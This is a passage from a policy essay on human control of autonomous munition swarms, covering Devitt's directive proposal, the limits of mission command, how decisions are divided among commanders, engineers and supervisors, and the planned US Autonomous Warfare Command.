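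The list does not include an expiry date. Devitt writes that a directive governs "a specified temporal period" without human contact, which implies that it ends with that period, but a munition swarm needs a stricter limit. A directive based on Monday's traffic count could be badly wrong on Thursday. Commanders could specify that the directive lapses at a stated hour, when contact returns and a person takes over, when the munitions detect many more vehicles than the staff had counted, or when engineers change the software or its settings. Under the last condition, raising the estimated hit probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would cancel the directive until the team had rerun the simulations.

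Devitt admits there is a wealth of evidence that the medical directives on which the proposal is based have not led to better outcomes. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few people can foresee all the choices that may arise. Devitt replies that a machine is easier to plan for because people can restrict its functions and it will not depart from its instructions. This only partly answers the problem, because even if the machine follows its instructions, conditions on the road below will not stay as the team imagined them.

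A patient who consents to treatment on the basis of misleading or incomplete information has not really decided, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander who approves a swarm without being told that its software misidentifies one civilian truck in fifty has not really decided to use a weapon with that error rate. The staff who withheld the figure would bear part of the blame.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an untested method in the chapter. Devitt predicts that the first directive for a weapon will take a lot of work and that a library of earlier directives will make later ones faster to write. But with a library, a busy officer would also be tempted to copy an old directive and sign it.

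### Mission command and its limits

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, sums up mission command as "what not how", meaning that the commander sets the aim and subordinates choose the means. Armies value it because detailed plans rarely work once the enemy starts to act. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

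A swarm resembles a good subordinate in that it receives a task and works out for itself which munition goes where. But an infantry lieutenant can also recognise when an order no longer makes sense. A lieutenant who finds refugees among the trucks can stop, ask or refuse, and may have to answer in court for going ahead. The swarm will only compare numbers, such as 1.5 and 2, unless someone has given it a rule about refugees and a way to recognise them.

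Commanders therefore have to write longer orders for a machine than for a person. Devitt expects orders for autonomous systems to contain many more options and authorised decision paths than orders for people, who need room to interpret. This undercuts the comparison with mission command, which is appealing because commanders can give short orders and rely on a subordinate's years of training and common sense.

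Trust doesn't carry over well either, because a machine's behaviour is easy to misread. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might treat it like a loyal dog, when it follows the sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour a familiar signal. A commander could similarly mistake a swarm's ten successful attacks on empty roads for good judgement, even though the swarm has never encountered a civilian truck.

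Mission command fits better one step higher, between the commander and the swarm's supervisor. The commander can order the supervisor to stop a column before it reaches a bridge and to keep strikes away from the village. The supervisor, who understands both instructions, decides which approved play to use, how many munitions to release at once and when to hold them back. The munitions get narrower instructions: a list, bounds, plays and a default.

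### Who should hold each decision

The division of roles in the table draws on the design choices above, the law on attacks and the evidence about supervisors' limits. No armed force or treaty prescribes it. The approving authority is the official who accepts the swarm into service.

| Role | Decisions | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|
| Approving authority | Which plays, group sizes, software versions and surroundings are acceptable | Must judge the munitions as a group, not only one at a time |
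| Engineer | How the coordination rule works; which error rates and hit probabilities the tests support | May not change an approved value without a new group test |
| Commander | The approved objects, their ranking, the bounds, the default, and whether to launch | May not go beyond the approved plays and conditions |
| Legal adviser | None; advises on what counts as one attack, whether a description of targets is specific enough, and which precautions are feasible | Does not take over the commander's judgement |
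| Swarm supervisor | When to release each stage, hold munitions back, remove an object or end the attack | May not add an object or widen the bounds |

The supervisor, the commander and the approving authority would each be able to tighten a limit immediately, but only the person who set it could relax it. A supervisor who saw children near truck 4 could remove the truck from the target list without asking anyone, but would have to ask the commander before adding a fifth launcher outside the area. Some targets would escape during the call, and possibly all those needing permission if the commander were out of reach, but someone who knows the whole plan would decide on any expansion.

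The commander also needs the facts that different people held separately in the case of truck C. A single page could set out the error rate, the traffic estimate, the rule on reallocation and the size of the permitted area, and the commander would sign it as part of the launch order. The commander could then see whether the area was too large or a list was worth the trouble. After a strike, investigators would know from the page what the commander had been told.

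The size of each group follows from the earlier time budget, because one person can usefully check about five separate targets in a one-minute attack. An army that wants to attack 20 targets in that minute has to provide more supervisors, accept a slower attack, or have staff verify the targets before launch so that the supervisor only has to watch for changes.

The scheme suits planned attacks by a large organisation. A four-person drone team near the front can't staff five roles, and its engineer may be a volunteer who updates the software overnight. Even in a team that small, the person who changes a setting shouldn't be the only one who decides that the swarm is safe to fly with it.

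### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. Most descriptions of its work concern supply, although its name suggests that it might direct swarms in battle. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes a command dedicated to "building and providing" autonomous and robotic capabilities. The mission approved by November, as quoted by Vincent, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, likewise says it focuses on advancing such capabilities across the services.

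Other details leave open the possibility that the command would also direct forces in operations. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that Hegseth called it a combatant command, the kind of headquarters that plans and runs operations. He also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which normally means control over people, money and purchases. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, his approach would combine procurement with operations. The approved mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean either supplying forces or using them.

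On balance, the new command's announced job is to develop, buy and sustain autonomous systems. None of these accounts describes it as having authority to approve a swarm's targets, set its bounds or decide how much a person must supervise. Regional commands seem likely to keep directing most attacks, and US Southern Command has already set up its own autonomous warfare branch. Myers and Tucker (2026) add in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will create a component command, which could bring the new headquarters closer to the forces that use the weapons.

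The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability and calls on the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command also needs legislation. If Congress doesn't provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Vincent reports that the services were due to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December, which matters because swarm supervisors will need training that existing specialties may not provide.

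An interim effort called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. It brings operators, engineers and companies together to develop systems in rapid cycles, and will test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

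Close contact between operators and engineers could help fix errors like the one that put truck C at risk. An engineer who hears about a mistaken strike the same evening can correct the recognition software before the next launch. But the correction may also change how the munitions divide their targets, and a unit in combat has a strong reason to fly the new version at once. If the command buys the swarm, updates it and judges whether each update is ready, there might be nobody outside the project who checks the swarm's behaviour before it flies again. The Pentagon could assign that check to its independent testing office, but only if the office can test updates as fast as they arrive.
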